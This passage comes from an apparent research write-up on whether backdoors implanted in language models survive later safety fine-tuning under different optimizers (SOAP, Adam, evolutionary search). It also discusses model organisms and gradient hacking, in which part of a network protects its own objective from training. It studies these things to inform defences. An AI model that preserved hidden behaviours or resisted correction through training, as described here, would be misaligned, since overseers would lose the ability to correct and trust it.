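| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | Yes | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | No | Still present | Still present |

The first two rows are the most relevant, because those models differed mainly in their optimizer. The backdoor installed with SOAP survived ordinary safety fine-tuning, which removed most of the backdoor installed with Adam. This is direct evidence that the choice of optimizer can affect how long an unwanted behavior lasts, even when the behavior looks equally strong at the start.

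The backdoor came back, however, when the team trained the pirate-speaking models to speak normally again, so pirate fine-tuning had evidently suppressed it rather than erased it. The pirate fine-tuning also somewhat reduced the models' general ability.

### How much to read into the SOAP result

The comparison used only one model for each optimizer, and the team says only that SOAP might make backdoors more robust. Changing the data had as large an effect as changing the optimizer, since the backdoor trained with Adam on data without distilled reasoning also survived. The original study found the opposite effect of distilled reasoning.

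The two optimizers also used the same learning rate, but that doesn't guarantee equally strong training, so the model trained with SOAP may have learned the backdoor more thoroughly. The team found that longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor more durable, and such differences can't be seen in a starting rate of 100%. An experimenter would need to tune the learning rate for each optimizer and repeat the runs before attributing the difference in durability to the optimizer.

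The results of the removal attempts were just as sensitive. With the 70B models, pirate fine-tuning removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate but took more than ten times as long at a third of that learning rate. In several runs of ordinary safety fine-tuning, the backdoor faded and then returned during the same training. A half-life would be misleading here because the backdoor's rate can fall below half and then recover. A single test at the end of training could also measure the backdoor at a low point.

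The result doesn't fit well with Lang and colleagues' ranking of optimizers, because SOAP uses more information about curvature than Adam does, yet its backdoor lasted longer. It agrees with Choi and colleagues' finding on unlearning. SOAP doesn't perturb the weights either, so if its effect is real, something other than smoothing must explain it. The experiment doesn't indicate what ES would do.

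### Are implanted behaviors a fair test?

Models with deliberately implanted flaws, called model organisms, may behave differently from models that acquire flaws by accident. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested several published sets of model organisms, including emergent misalignment models. Most had less coherent preferences than the models they came from, and many followed instructions less well. In one set, 15% of answers mentioned fictional names from the training data, often in reply to unrelated prompts.

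Commenters disputed how serious this was. One pointed out that scores on a general knowledge test had barely changed, and that a model trained to be poetic or flattering can be expected to follow instructions less precisely. Still, general damage is a problem for experiments on durability, because if one optimizer damages a model more than another while installing the same behavior, later training may affect the two models differently for that reason alone.

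The training method also affects how easily tools that examine a model's internals can find an implanted behavior. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this on 61 such models, which they built with seven training techniques. The results depended strongly on the training objective, the behavior, the model and how they generated the data. Large differences remained after they accounted for how strongly each model showed the behavior. They didn't study durability, but their findings are a good reason to test an optimizer on several behaviors and models before drawing conclusions.

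### Could a model steer its own training?

Some researchers worry about gradient hacking, in which part of a network develops its own objective and influences the training updates to protect it. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) argues that gradient descent gives a network almost no opportunity to do this, and that weaker optimizers such as genetic algorithms give it much more. If so, evolutionary search could make this kind of unwanted behavior last longer.

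The argument relies on five properties of gradient descent. It adjusts every weight at once, each according to that weight's own effect on the loss. It moves in the steepest direction rather than any direction that lowers the loss. It keeps no record of past losses, so a network can't do worse now in order to do better later. It ignores interactions between weights, and it ignores the loss even a short distance away. A genetic algorithm lacks the first two properties because it keeps or discards whole networks, so a harmful part can survive if it is attached to a useful one and the whole network scores well.

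ES is closer to gradient descent in this respect. On average, it moves the weights in the steepest direction on the smoothed objective, so each weight moves according to its own effect on that objective. The basic version also carries only the weights from one round to the next. A single update is very noisy, but the noise doesn't favor any particular part of the network.

ES lacks the last two properties because its copies test changes to many weights at once, some distance from the current weights. Suppose a hidden mechanism made the reward collapse whenever training weakened it slightly. According to Conjecture, gradient descent would trigger the collapse and then repair the damage, because the slope at the current weights would not reflect the nearby collapse. Under ES, copies with a weakened mechanism would score badly, and the update would protect the mechanism by moving away from them.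 But the noise would also trigger the collapse in many copies and lower the smoothed reward, so ES would favor weights without the mechanism if it could reach them.

Conjecture also concedes that a gradient hacker could survive for long in a very flat region, where gradient descent barely moves the weights. ES might be better at removing it there, because its random drift keeps changing weights that don't affect the reward. The whole argument is theoretical. The author tried to build simple gradient hackers by hand and failed, but cautions that the failure might be due to a lack of creativity rather than the difficulty of the problem.
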